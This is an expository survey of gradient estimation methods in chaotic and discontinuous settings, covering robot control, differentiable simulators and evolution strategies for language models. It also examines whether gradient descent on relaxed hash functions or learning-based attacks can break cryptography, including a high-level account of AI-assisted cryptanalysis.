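In *PIPPS*, Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) encountered the same problem in robot control while trying to explain an earlier failure. A method called PILCO could learn control tasks from very little data by learning a model of the system and then improving the controller inside that model. It approximated the predicted states at each step with a single bell curve. When researchers instead simulated many random runs and differentiated through them, learning failed, and they attributed the failure to local minima.

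Parmas and colleagues tested this on the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves back and forth to swing up a pendulum and balance it. They simulated 1,000 runs at a time and moved the controller's parameters along a random line. The exact estimate was accurate at one end of the line, but at the other its variance was about 400,000 times higher, so an accurate estimate there would have taken about 400 million runs. The sampled estimate remained usable along the whole line. It also agreed with the slope they got by comparing the objective at two well-separated points, which suggests that the smoothed objective had a clear slope throughout. As on the logistic map, clipping the exact estimate can't help, because its direction is random as well as its size.

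The exact estimate is still useful where slopes are moderate, so they combined the two. If the exact estimate has variance v₁ and the sampled one has variance v₀, and their errors are independent, the best weight for the exact estimate is

α = v₀/(v₀ + v₁),

with the remaining 1 − α going to the sampled one. This is inverse-variance weighting, and the combined variance, v₀v₁/(v₀ + v₁), is lower than either. For the ripple at w = 100, the exact estimate gets a weight of only about 1.5%.

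Using a single weight to combine the estimates over the whole run would waste information, because slopes through a few steps are often useful even when slopes through hundreds are not. Total propagation therefore computes a new weight at every step of the backward pass and passes the combined estimate to the previous step. Even when the exact estimate for the full run had more than a million times the variance of the others, using it over short stretches cut the variance by 10–50% for batches of up to 250 runs.

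The success rates below come from 100 repetitions of each learning experiment, with 300 simulated runs per estimate. In the cart-pole rows, the cost depends on the pendulum's angle.

| Task | Exact | Sampled | Total propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, very low noise | 69% | 57% | 82% |
| Cart-pole, ordinary noise | 74% | 96% | 99% |
| Cart-pole, 16 times the ordinary noise variance | 11% | 45% | 40% |
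| Unicycle balancing, low noise | 80% | 47% | 94% |

With little noise, the sampled estimate does worse than the exact one, which is consistent with the factor 1/σ² in its variance bound. When Parmas and colleagues multiplied the variance of the model's noise by 100 in the first task, total propagation succeeded 96% of the time. So it can help to add noise to a simulation purely to get a better gradient.

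Better gradient estimates did not always produce better results. With a cost based on the position of the pendulum's tip, the pendulum could swing up from either side, and total propagation succeeded in 54% of the low-noise experiments, compared with 92% for the original PILCO. Parmas and colleagues suspect that PILCO's single bell curve helps by forcing all the predicted runs to one side.

### Contacts and near-jumps

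Inverse-variance weighting relies on measured variances, which can be badly wrong when the objective contains a near-jump. Suppose f rises from 0 to 1 along a straight ramp only 0.01 wide and is flat on both sides, and let σ = 1. At the middle of the ramp, the smoothed function has a slope of about 0.40. The slope of f is 100 on the ramp, but only about one draw in 250 lands there. In about two-thirds of batches of 100 draws, no draw lands on the ramp, so the exact-gradient estimate and its measured variance are both zero. One draw on the ramp would change the estimate to 1, which is also far from 0.40.

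The sampled estimate avoids this problem because f has different values on the two sides of the ramp. With a baseline of 0.5, a batch of 100 draws gives an estimate of 0.40 with a standard error of about 0.03. But when the exact estimate's measured variance is zero, inverse-variance weighting gives the exact estimate all the weight (α = 1), so the combined estimate is zero.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues call this empirical bias in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022). For a continuous function, the estimate from exact gradients is right on average with enough draws, but with a realistic number it is usually wrong, even though it looks precise. If the ramp narrows to a true jump, more draws no longer remove the bias, because the slope is zero at every point drawn. The steep sigmoid has the same problem.

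Simulators contain many near-jumps. The force of dry friction reverses when the direction of sliding reverses, and many simulators replace this jump with a steep ramp. A narrower ramp is more realistic, but the true variance of the exact estimate grows in inverse proportion to the ramp's width. Shapes cause jumps too. A thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it, and rounding off the top of the wall only turns the jump into a very steep slope.

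Suh and colleagues also studied contacts that are steep but not rare. Many simulators model a collision as a stiff spring that pushes overlapping objects apart. In one task, the optimiser had to choose 200 successive forces on one block to push a second block to a target. The exact estimate did better than the sampled one with a soft spring (stiffness 10) and worse with a stiff spring (stiffness 1000). On a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system, the exact estimate became noisier than the sampled one as the horizon grew. When noise is added to the actions, Suh and colleagues' bound on the sampled estimate's variance grows with the horizon times the number of noise values per step, but doesn't depend on the simulator's slopes.

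Jumps can change where the optimiser ends up as well as how fast it gets there. In one task, a ball had to strike a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum as possible. The exact estimate pushed the solution so far that the ball missed the bar, and the optimiser never recovered. In a simple tennis game, a controller with 21 parameters moved a paddle for 200 steps to bounce balls to a target. The controller trained with the exact estimate still missed many balls, while the one trained with the sampled estimate worked from a range of starting positions.

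Their remedy limits α when the two estimates disagree. The user sets a tolerance γ, and a margin for the sampled estimate's error, plus α times the distance between the estimates, must not exceed it. If the margin alone exceeds γ, the method uses only the sampled estimate. The mixture succeeded on the tennis task and converged slightly faster than the sampled estimate alone.

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments and confirmed that jumps make plain inverse-variance weighting fail. On the friction and tennis tasks, both the exact estimate and the plain mixture stalled, while mixtures with a safeguard against jumps kept improving. But the safeguard's tolerance needed careful tuning, with values from 0.005 to 10^8 depending on the task. With small batches, the sampled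 estimate was so noisy that the safeguard often discarded good exact gradients.

The proposed test compares how much the objective's values vary within a batch with how much its slopes vary. On the ramp, half the values are 0 and half are 1, yet all the slopes are usually zero, which can't happen on a smooth function. When the test detects such a mismatch, the method uses only the sampled estimate. The test's one main setting was fixed at 0.3 for all the tasks from the earlier paper, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 worked about as well on the optimisation tasks.

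They then asked whether jumps are the main obstacle in ordinary robotics benchmarks. They used CartPole, Ant and a one-legged robot called Hopper, and made the contacts 10 times stiffer than usual for Ant and 50 times for Hopper. Suh and colleagues' safeguard did no better than plain inverse-variance weighting on either robot, even after they tried tolerances from 10 to a million. Using a separate weight for every time step and every component of the action earned the highest reward on Ant and improved on plain weighting on Hopper, where a rival method called GIPPO failed to learn. On CartPole, which has no contacts, every method except the purely sampled estimate reached a similar reward.

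Variance therefore seems to be the bigger problem on these benchmarks, and weighting at each step handles it. A plausible reason is that a walking robot touches the ground repeatedly, so nearly every batch includes some steep slopes and the measured variance is a reasonable indicator of them. In tennis, by contrast, the crucial event is whether the paddle meets the ball at all. The robotics evidence covers only three tasks, though, and Onoda and colleagues did not run their own jump test on them. They inferred that the test was unnecessary because the older safeguard had not helped.

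### Short rollouts with a learned value function

Another way to control the variance is to backpropagate through fewer steps. Metz and colleagues tried this on Ant, with runs of 400 steps. Backpropagation through all 400 never produced a useful controller, despite an extensive search over settings. When the gradient was cut every few steps, the robot learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only when the number of steps between cuts fell within a narrow intermediate range. Cutting removes the long products of Jacobians from the gradient, but it also removes the effect of each action on rewards beyond the cut, so short windows favour lunging over walking.

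Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, supply the missing part with a second neural network. This value function, or critic, learns to predict the total future reward from any state. Apart from a discount on later rewards, the controller's objective over a window of h steps is

r(1) + r(2) + ⋯ + r(h) + V(s(h)),

where r(t) is the reward at step t and V(s(h)) is the critic's prediction from the last state. The gradient flows back through the h simulated steps and stops. The next window starts where the last one ended, and the critic trains on the rewards collected along the way. Because the critic is a smooth function fitted to many noisy outcomes, it also smooths the long-term part of the objective.

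On a simulated humanoid with runs of 1,000 steps, the ordinary gradient had a norm above one million, and the objective had many jumps, partly because a run ended when the robot fell over. Xu and colleagues used a critic and backpropagated through shorter windows. Windows of 32 steps, with 64 simulations in parallel, worked on all the tasks they tried. When they compared windows of 4 to 128 steps on Ant, 16 and 32 gave the best results. Without the critic, the method didn't learn a reasonable controller on any of the four main tasks. With backpropagation through windows of 128 steps and no critic, Ant learned to lean forward and stand still.

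The largest gain came on a humanoid with 152 simulated muscles. The method took about 35 minutes to match the reward that PPO reached after more than ten hours. It was over 17 times faster and used 382 times fewer simulation steps. PPO beat every use of the gradient in Metz and colleagues' experiments, but those had no critic. Sampled estimates also need a great deal of data when there are as many muscles to control as this humanoid has. PPO learned faster at the very start of training, and Xu and colleagues suggest this is because the critic needs some experience before its predictions are useful.

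Even a 32-step gradient may include terms that aren't needed to train the controller. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) changed one line of Xu and colleagues' code so that the gradient no longer passed backwards through the controller's observations. The gradient still accounted for how an action affected later physical states, but ignored how those states would change the controller's later actions. With all other settings unchanged, performance was comparable.

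### Rewards without slopes in language models

With language models, there is often nothing to backpropagate through. A program may check a model's answer to a mathematics problem and return 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer is a string of words, and neither the choice of words nor the check has a useful slope. Reinforcement learning handles this with a sampled estimate in which the randomness lies in the words. The model writes several answers, and the update is the average of

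(R − b) ∇ log p(answer),

where R is an answer's reward and p is the probability that the model gives to it. Backpropagation supplies the gradient of log p, but nobody differentiates the reward. PPO and GRPO, two popular algorithms for training language models, are refinements of this idea.

Evolution strategies put the randomness in the model's parameters instead, exactly as in the definition of smoothing, and need no backpropagation. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied them to models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies of the model per update, although the variance bound suggests this should fail. Its main test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target.

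Qiu and colleagues found that evolution strategies beat the reinforcement-learning methods PPO and GRPO on the Countdown task for all seven models they tried. On Qwen-2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5%, against 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning run. The narrowest win was on LLaMA-3.2-1B, 16.8% against 14.5%. They used the same settings for every evolution-strategies run but searched a small grid of settings for each reinforcement-learning run. Countdown is a narrow task, but *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes evolution strategies as competitive with reinforcement learning in many domains, including mathematical reasoning.

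For 3 billion parameters and 30 copies, the formula for a linear function gives a typical error of about 10,000 times the length of the gradient. Such an estimate can still be useful, because the error is spread over billions of directions. On average, a step of size η along the estimate gains η|g|² from the slope, the same as a step along the true gradient. The error does harm only where the objective curves. If the reward of an already trained model curves noticeably in only a few directions, most of the error does almost no harm, and the problem is much easier than one would expect from the number of parameters. This explanation would fit the results of Qiu and colleagues, though they don't establish it.

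Training from scratch seems to need far more copies. Sarkar and colleagues made large numbers of copies practical by perturbing each table of weights with the product of two thin tables, which take little memory and computation to store and apply. This loses little accuracy. According to the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, even the thinnest possible tables raise the variance factor for a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights only from 1,000,001 to 1,004,003.

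Sarkar and colleagues trained a small recurrent language model that calculates entirely in integers, so its operations have no useful slopes. They used up to 1,048,576 perturbed copies of the model per update. Its test error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer they trained with backpropagation and plain stochastic gradient descent. The comparison doesn't show that sampling is generally better for training language models, because the two models had different designs and plain gradient descent is a weak way to train a transformer.

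## Can gradient descent invert a hash function once it has been made differentiable?

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of bits, called a hash. A website, for example, can store only the hash of each user's password, then hash what the user types at login and check that the two hashes match. This is safe only if a thief who steals the hashes can't work backwards to a password. In *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024) call this property preimage resistance, meaning that it is infeasible to find any message that produces a given hash.

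SHA-256, one of the most widely used hash functions, cuts the message into blocks of 512 bits, puts each block through 64 rounds of scrambling and produces 256 bits. The older SHA-1 has 80 rounds and produces 160 bits. Every round consists of simple operations on 32-bit words: rotations, the logical operations NOT, AND and XOR (which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1), and addition that discards any overflow. All of these steps are public, so one could try to treat the hash like any other long program, measure how far the hash of a guessed message is from the target, and carry the gradient back to the message.

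### From bits to real numbers

The real hash has no useful slopes, because a bit can't change by a tiny amount. Relaxation gets round this by replacing bits and logical operations with real numbers and smooth formulas that agree with them at 0 and 1. Goncharov (2019), in *Using fuzzy bits and neural networks to partially invert few rounds*, let each bit take any value between 0 and 1 and used these formulas:

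NOT a = 1 − a

a AND b = ab

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

Addition works column by column. If a and b are the two bits in a column and c is the carry from the previous column, the sum bit is s = a XOR b XOR c, and the carry into the next column is (a + b + c − s)/2. Rotations only move bits, so they need no formula.

The relaxed hash gives the correct hash for every message made of 0s and 1s. It also has a gradient everywhere, so a computer can backpropagate through it as it would through a neural network.

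### Why the signal dies

XOR is easier to follow after a change of variable. Let u = 1 − 2a, so that a bit of 0 becomes 1, a bit of 1 becomes −1, and a completely undecided bit of 1/2 becomes 0. Then

1 − 2(a + b − 2ab) = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b),

so XOR simply multiplies the u values. Take twenty bits that are all fairly close to 0, at 0.1. Each has u = 0.8, and their XOR has u = 0.8^20, or about 0.012, which corresponds to a bit of about 0.494. Twenty fairly definite inputs have produced an almost completely undecided output.

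The gradient shrinks in the same way. The slope of the output with respect to any one bit's u is the product of the other nineteen u values, 0.8^19, or about 0.014. With a hundred bits it is about 2.5 × 10^(−10). This is the vanishing gradient problem of recurrent networks, with the other bits' u values as the factors. With no information about the message, the natural choice is to start every bit at 1/2, where all the slopes of the XOR are exactly zero.

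Addition loses certainty too. If the three inputs to a column all have u values of size 0.8, the sum bit's u value has size 0.51. The carry's u value has an average size of about 0.73 over the possible combinations of signs, but the carry feeds into the next column, where more certainty is lost.

Goncharov demonstrated the effect on the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." He kept all but one of the message's bits at exactly 0 or 1, moved the remaining bit gradually from 0 to 1, and watched one bit of the SHA-1 hash. After 20 of the 80 rounds, moving the message bit from 0 to 10^(−12) was enough to make the hash bit 0.5 in double precision.

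Such a tiny change can do so much because the hash uses the same message bit over and over again. The XOR of a bit with itself is always 0, but the relaxed formula gives 2a(1 − a), which is 1/2 when a is 1/2. The formula handles the two copies as if they were unrelated. XORing N copies of a bit gives u^N, and with a = 10^(−12) it takes about 18 trillion copies to bring the result within rounding error of 1/2. That is less outlandish than it sounds. The number of routes from a message bit to a hash bit multiplies from round to round, and a factor of 4.6 per round produces 18 trillion routes in 20 rounds. (This is only a rough estimate, since SHA-1 also contains ANDs and carries.)

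### What the slopes mean at exact bits

The slopes don't vanish if every message bit is exactly 0 or 1, because every u is then 1 or −1. But the slopes contain much less information than one might hope.

The best-behaved relaxation is the multilinear extension. *Thinking Out of the Box* (2025) defines a multilinear polynomial as one that is linear in each variable separately, so 3xy + 4y qualifies and x² + 3y does not. Every function of bits agrees with exactly one such polynomial, as *On Graphs and the Gotsman-Linial Conjecture for d = 2* (2017) notes. If all the bits but one are held fixed, the graph is a straight line whose slope is the value at 1 minus the value at 0. Messages whose bits are all exactly 0 or 1 are the corners of a cube with one dimension per bit, and the gradient at a corner lists how the value changes along each edge to a neighbouring corner. Flipping each bit in turn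 and running the ordinary hash gives the same list without calculus.

Knowing how flipping each message bit changes the objective helps guide the search for most objectives, but not for a good hash function, which is designed so that flipping one bit changes about half the output bits in no discernible pattern. Suppose the objective is the number of wrong bits in a 256-bit hash. A random message gets about 128 wrong, with a standard deviation of 8. If the hash scrambles well, the 512 neighbours of a 512-bit message, each differing from it by one bit, are about as good as 512 random guesses, and the best of them has about 104 wrong bits. Moving to that neighbour doesn't make the next step easier, because its own neighbours average 128 wrong bits again.

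Goncharov's relaxation replaces one operation at a time, and the result generally isn't multilinear when the hash uses a bit more than once. For example, the relaxed XOR of a bit a with itself is 2a(1 − a), which contains a square. Its slope at a = 0 is 2, although flipping the bit changes nothing. With N copies of the bit XORed together, the slope at 0 is N, the number of routes from the bit to the output, but flipping the bit changes the output only if N is odd.

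The exact multilinear extension isn't a practical alternative for a whole hash. *A Study of Parallel Continuous Local Search* (2026) notes that computing its coefficients for a general logical formula may take an exponential amount of computation. The coefficients are easy to compute for some simple constraints, such as those that depend only on how many of the variables are true. *FourierSAT* (Kyrillidis, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2019) presents a solver for logic problems that relaxes constraints using the multilinear extension and follows the gradient to guide its search. It was more robust than other solvers on certain classes of problems, so gradients of relaxed logic are sometimes useful. Hash functions are a particularly bad case because their designers set out to destroy any relationship between small changes in the message and small changes in the hash.

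### Goncharov's experiments

Goncharov trained a neural network to produce a message from a hash, rather than adjusting the message bits directly. The relaxed hash function then hashed that message, and the loss measured how far the result was from the original hash. The gradient flowed back through the relaxed hash into the network's weights. He also trained networks on a single hash, which is closer to plain descent on one message, and the average results were usually similar.

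To test the network, he generated 1,024 new random messages, gave it their hashes, rounded its answers to 0s and 1s, and ran the real hash function on them. He then counted the wrong output bits and compared that count with the count for random messages. The hash functions he tested had far fewer rounds than the standard versions.

| Hash function | Rounds | Message length (bits) | Wrong bits, network | Wrong bits, random guessing |
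|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-1 | 1 of 80 | 32 | 2.9 | 16.1 |
| SHA-1 | 2 of 80 | 64 | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| SHA-1 | 5 of 80 | 160 | 64.8 | 80.0 |
| SHA-256 | 1 of 64 | 32 | 6.1 | 32.0 |
| SHA-256 | 2 of 64 | 64 | 40.8 | 64.1 |
| SHA-256 | 4 of 64 | 128 | 110.0 | 128.1 |

Random guessing does better with fewer rounds only because many output bits haven't changed yet. For SHA-1, the network made 82% fewer errors than random guessing with one round, 59% fewer with two and 19% fewer with five. With seven or eight rounds and messages longer than 160 bits, it got about 80 of the 160 bits wrong, no better than chance.

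Shorter messages were easier. When only 32 bits of the message were unknown, the network got an average of 32.6 bits wrong on five-round SHA-1 and found an exact solution for 60 of the 1,024 hashes.

These results look even weaker because the tasks are easy. In each of the first 16 rounds, SHA-1 and SHA-256 add a new 32-bit word of the message to numbers that depend only on the previous state. In every version in the table, the output contains enough of the intermediate results to recover the words one by one by subtraction. The security of the full functions comes from later rounds, which reuse mixtures of the earlier words. The network therefore failed on problems that a short program can solve exactly, so its failure is better evidence about gradient descent than about the strength of the hash.

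The network had trouble inverting even a single addition. In one experiment, Goncharov gave it a 32-bit number, and it had to find two numbers with that sum. The number itself and zero would always have been a correct answer. The network got an average of about 0.5 bits wrong per test and was exactly right only about half the time.

### When XOR is easy and when it is hard

Goncharov concluded that addition was the main obstacle in SHA-1. When he replaced every addition in the two-round version with XOR, the network inverted all 1,024 test hashes of 64-bit messages with no wrong bits.

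XOR can make the signal vanish, but in this weakened version each output bit depends on only one or two message bits, because XOR has no carries and the remaining logic in the first two rounds acts on known constants. The products of u values therefore have very few factors. With real addition, an output bit can depend on every lower bit in the word. The signal vanishes when many uncertain bits are combined, whichever operation combines them.

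His experiments with SHA-3, a newer standard, fit this explanation. SHA-3 uses no addition. The network inverted one round perfectly for 64-bit messages, but with two rounds it got 127.6 bits wrong, against 128.2 for random guessing. Goncharov then removed everything except θ, the step mainly responsible for spreading the influence of each bit. This step replaces every bit with the XOR of eleven bits. With two rounds of θ and 128-bit messages, the network got 102.8 bits wrong, against 127.9 for guessing. It seemed unable to invert three rounds even with 32-bit messages. Yet a hash made only of XORs is a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve almost instantly by eliminating one unknown at a time.

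A different choice of formulas might help, and Goncharov did try others. His SHA-3 figures come from a relaxation in which XOR doesn't shrink the slopes. It represents a bit by an angle, with no rotation for 0 and half a turn for 1, and XOR adds the angles. But this makes the landscape rugged. If the same bit enters an XOR many times, its angle goes round the circle many times as the bit moves from 0 to 1, and the output zigzags like the humps of the logistic map. On SHA-3 the two relaxations performed about equally well. On other hash functions the angle relaxation sometimes did worse, because the network settled on values far from 0 and 1 that no longer worked after rounding.

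### How much weight the study can bear

Goncharov doesn't consider the method an attack or think it has any practical value for breaking hash functions, at least on its own. His list of ideas for further work includes abandoning the approach completely. But he does see the small advantage over guessing as a sign that some information can travel back from the hash to the message.

This was a small study by one person. The networks in the reported results had at most four layers and 1,024 units per layer, and most trained on 1,024 messages per pass. He stopped some runs before the loss had levelled off. But repeated runs gave nearly identical results, and none of the alternative formulas or optimisers he tried made a significant difference.

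No close replication seems to exist, but one informal project had similar results. *SAT-based, MILP, and belief propagation preimage attacks on SHA-256*, a software repository with results from 2020, ranks eleven methods for inverting shortened versions of SHA-256. Two methods that optimise real-valued bits came eighth and ninth, and a neural network with backpropagation through the hash came last. The author describes the network as unfinished, so its low rank is weak evidence. Even the best methods failed at the 17th round, which is the first to reuse earlier message words.

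The top two places went to SAT solvers, programs that search for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. They try out values, look for contradictions and learn from each one which combinations to avoid. Zaikin (2026) used this kind of discrete search in *Preimage attacks on round-reduced MD5, SHA-1, and SHA-256* to exactly invert the 24-round core of SHA-1 and the 19-round core of SHA-256. The previous records, 23 and 16 rounds, dated from 2012. These results go far beyond what Goncharov's networks could do, but the full functions have many more rounds, and Zaikin describes SHA-256 as secure.

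### Trained AI systems can still do cryptanalysis

Neural networks may still be useful for breaking cryptography, because a network trained by gradient descent doesn't have to send gradients through the cipher or hash it is used to attack. It can learn from examples or reason about the design as a human expert would.

In *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?*, Shafran, Malach and colleagues describe an early success of learning from examples. In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a network on pairs of messages encrypted with a shortened version of Speck, a small cipher, to tell whether the two original messages differed in a particular way or were unrelated. The network outperformed classical methods for five to eight rounds, and Gohr used it in an attack on 11 of the cipher's 22 rounds. He estimated that his attack would take 2^38 steps, compared with 2^46 for the best earlier attack, although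 his needed more encrypted data. Researchers still disagree about how far such methods outperform classical ones.

Shafran and colleagues also prove that learning by gradients needn't be a handicap in itself. A conventional attack can inspect each example individually, whereas gradient descent receives only a gradient averaged over all of them. But with a suitably designed model and loss, the averaged gradient shows whether any example begins with a given string of bits. One can recover all the examples by extending the string bit by bit, then run any conventional attack on them. The proof shows that averaging doesn't rule out an attack, but it relies on specially constructed models, so it doesn't show that an ordinary network would find one.

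The clearest counterexample came in July 2026 and involved a language model attacking HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message) designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no users were at risk, but restoring the lost security would mean doubling the key size, which would remove much of the scheme's appeal.

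The model found the weakness by reviewing the literature, reasoning about the mathematics and running experiments. The model had been trained with gradient descent, but the attack didn't require a differentiable version of HAWK. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He thinks the model applied well-known tools much more thoroughly than anyone had before.

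HAWK was not an isolated case. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to break a large collection of published designs, including many hash functions. To succeed, a model had to write a program that carried out the attack. The models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 designs with known practical attacks. Each model also broke the full-strength versions of between 6 and 12 of the 142 designs for which the researchers knew of no practical attack. Some of these successes exploited gaps in a design's specification, but the models also found flaws that seem to have been unknown.

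None of this means that AI can invert SHA-256. HAWK is a public-key scheme, which needs a neat mathematical structure to work, and that structure may contain a shortcut that everyone has missed. Green contrasts such schemes with symmetric ciphers, which designers deliberately make messy and hard to untangle, and doubts that more machine reasoning will be enough to break these ciphers. Hash functions like SHA-256 use the same kind of scrambling. For SHA-1, Anthropic reports improving on existing attacks by only a factor of less than ten.

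## When does the gradient say nothing about the answer?

The relaxed hash's gradient vanishes as it propagates back to the message. But a gradient can also be large, correct and easy to compute, and still be almost the same whatever function the network is supposed to learn. Even without chaos or local minima, gradient descent then takes nearly the same steps whatever the right answer is, so it finds that answer only by luck.

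The standard example is the parity function. Suppose someone secretly picks a subset of d bits and then provides any number of random bit strings, each labelled by whether the subset contains an odd or even number of ones. The task is to predict the labels of new strings. If we write 0 as 1 and 1 as −1, as in the previous section, the label is the product of the bits in the subset. There are 2^d possible subsets, each giving a different target function.

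### One signal shared among many targets

Let h be the target function, let p(x) be the network's output for input x, and let w be the network's parameters. The usual squared loss is

F_h(w) = ½ E[(p(x) − h(x))²],

where E is the average over inputs. If g(x) is the gradient of p(x) with respect to w, the gradient of the loss is

∇F_h(w) = E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

Only the second term depends on the target. It measures how strongly the target correlates with the slopes of the network's output.

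Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, measure the informativeness of the gradient by how much it varies when the target is a random member of a set H:

Var = E_h |∇F_h(w) − E_h′ ∇F_h′(w)|².

This variance measures how much the gradient changes when only the target changes and the network and its parameters stay fixed. A small variance means that the gradient barely depends on the answer. The variance of the exact and sampled gradient estimates instead measured random error in estimating a single gradient, so a small value was good.

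Their theorem applies when the targets are mutually uncorrelated, meaning that E[h(x)h′(x)] = 0 for any two of them, and when each has an average square of at most 1. Let G(w)² be an upper bound on the average squared length of g(x). Then

Var ≤ G(w)²/|H|,

where |H| is the number of targets. The same bound holds for common classification losses.

The proof is essentially Pythagoras's theorem. If we treat functions as vectors, with E[h(x)h′(x)] as the dot product, uncorrelated targets are perpendicular. The squares of a vector's components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than the square of its length. Applying this to each entry of g shows that the squared signals |E[h(x)g(x)]|² sum to at most G² over all the targets, so their average is at most G²/|H|. A better-designed network can correlate more with some targets, but only by correlating less with others, unless it has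 a larger G.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated, because their product is the parity of the bits in exactly one of the two subsets, which is 1 as often as −1 on random strings. With 2^d targets, the typical size of the signal is at most 2^(−d/2) times G. The factor 2^(−d/2) is about 3 × 10^(−5) for 30 bits and 9 × 10^(−16) for 100 bits.

In practice, networks train on samples, so sampling error hides the signal much sooner than rounding error does. A gradient averaged over N random examples has an error of roughly G/√N. With 1,000 examples and 30 bits, the error is about a thousand times larger than the signal. Reducing the error to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples in a single step, as many as there are 30-bit strings.

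Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested this with a network that had one hidden layer of 10d ReLUs, where d is the number of input bits. A ReLU outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A layer of this size can represent every parity on d bits, but accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as d increased. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable amount of training.

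The theorem still allows gradient descent to succeed when G is very large. Consider a model with one weight for every subset, whose output is the weighted sum of all 2^d parities. Its loss is a perfectly round bowl, so gradient descent finds the answer in one step. For this model G² is 2^d, so the bound on the variance is 1 and the gradient carries plenty of signal. But the model needs about a billion weights for 30 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits.

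### Waves and modular arithmetic

Rapidly oscillating targets cause the same problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Shamir about targets of the form ψ(v·x), where ψ is a fixed periodic function and v is an unknown vector of length r. For smooth input distributions, such as a broad bell curve, the variance of the gradient falls exponentially as r and the number of inputs d grow together. When the target oscillates many times across the data, a guess with a slightly wrong v is practically uncorrelated with the target, so nearly every wrong guess has about the same error.

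The gradient can be uninformative even when the target function has only one input, if its frequency can be very high. *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-Frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) studies waves ψ(ax) whose frequency a is a random whole number below A. These waves are only approximately uncorrelated, and the bound on the gradient's variance falls more slowly, roughly like 1/√A. In the paper's experiment, a small network had to learn the fractional part of ax from 1,000 examples. For large A, its squared error never fell below 1/12, the error from always answering ½.

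They prove a similar bound of about 1/√p for multiplying by a secret number modulo a prime p. According to earlier studies they cite, networks can learn modular multiplication for small primes such as 97, often after a long period without progress, but never learn it for larger primes.

Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, assumes that the family of targets is pairwise independent, instead of assuming that the targets are uncorrelated. Pairwise independence means that, for a random target h and any two different inputs x and x′, h(x) gives no information about h(x′). The target's contributions to the gradient from different inputs are then unrelated, so they largely cancel in the average, and they cancel more fully when there are more different inputs.

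Takhanov measures the spread of the inputs by their collision entropy, C = −ln P(x = x′), where x and x′ are two independent draws. If ε measures how far the family is from pairwise independence, the variance of the gradient is at most of order

ε + e^(−C/2),

multiplied by factors that depend on the network and the loss. This bound covers many more losses and input distributions than the theorem for uncorrelated targets. It is also looser. For parities on uniformly random bits, it gives about 2^(−d/2) for the variance, where the earlier theorem gives 2^(−d).

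His main application is Learning with Errors, a problem on which several new standards for quantum-resistant cryptography rely. The secret is a list s of n whole numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each example consists of a random list a of the same kind and the number

b = s·a + e (mod q),

where e is a small random error. Without the errors, anyone could find s by solving linear equations. With them, every known algorithm that uses a reasonable number of examples takes exponential time.

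In practice n is about 544 and q about 1,000, which puts Takhanov's bound on the variance near 10^(−800). The signal is the square root of this, about 10^(−400), which is far below the smallest positive number that double precision can store, about 5 × 10^(−324). So a network trained on random examples to imitate s·a has no usable gradient unless its own slopes are astronomically large.

A similar problem, called a barren plateau, can occur when researchers train quantum circuits by gradient descent. The gradient is so concentrated around its average that it provides practically no direction for adjusting the circuit's parameters. Takhanov treats this as the same phenomenon.

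### Changing the inputs

All these bounds depend on the distribution of the inputs, and a different distribution can restore the signal. In a parity of 15 out of 30 bits, if ones and zeros are equally common, no single bit is correlated with the label, whether or not it belongs to the subset. If each bit is instead 0 with probability 95%, its average is 0.9 in the ±1 notation. The average product of the label and a bit is then 0.9^14, or about 0.23, if the bit belongs to the subset, and 0.9^16, or about 0.19, if it doesn't. Tens of thousands of examples are enough to measure this difference for every bit and so identify the subset.

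In Learning with Errors, restricting the numbers in a to a range from 0 to some limit below q lowers the collision entropy and raises Takhanov's bound. Takhanov discusses an earlier attack on secrets of 50 numbers, each 0 or 1 and mostly 0. A network recovered the whole secret when the inputs covered 40% of the full range. When they covered 65%, it got 74–88% of the numbers right, which is barely better than the 70–84% it would have got by guessing 0 for every number.

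But an attacker usually can't choose the inputs, and waiting for suitable ones would take far too long. If all 50 numbers in an example must fall within 40% of the range, only about one random example in 10^20 qualifies. More recent attacks therefore do a lot of preprocessing to compute examples with smaller inputs from the existing ones. Takhanov reports that one such attack came close to the sizes used in the standards, but for secrets that were mostly zeros.

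A small bound can rule out a signal, but a larger one doesn't prove that a signal exists. When every input is 0 or 1, the bound at n = 544 is still only about 10^(−79), so much of the success of these attacks must come from the special form of the secrets.

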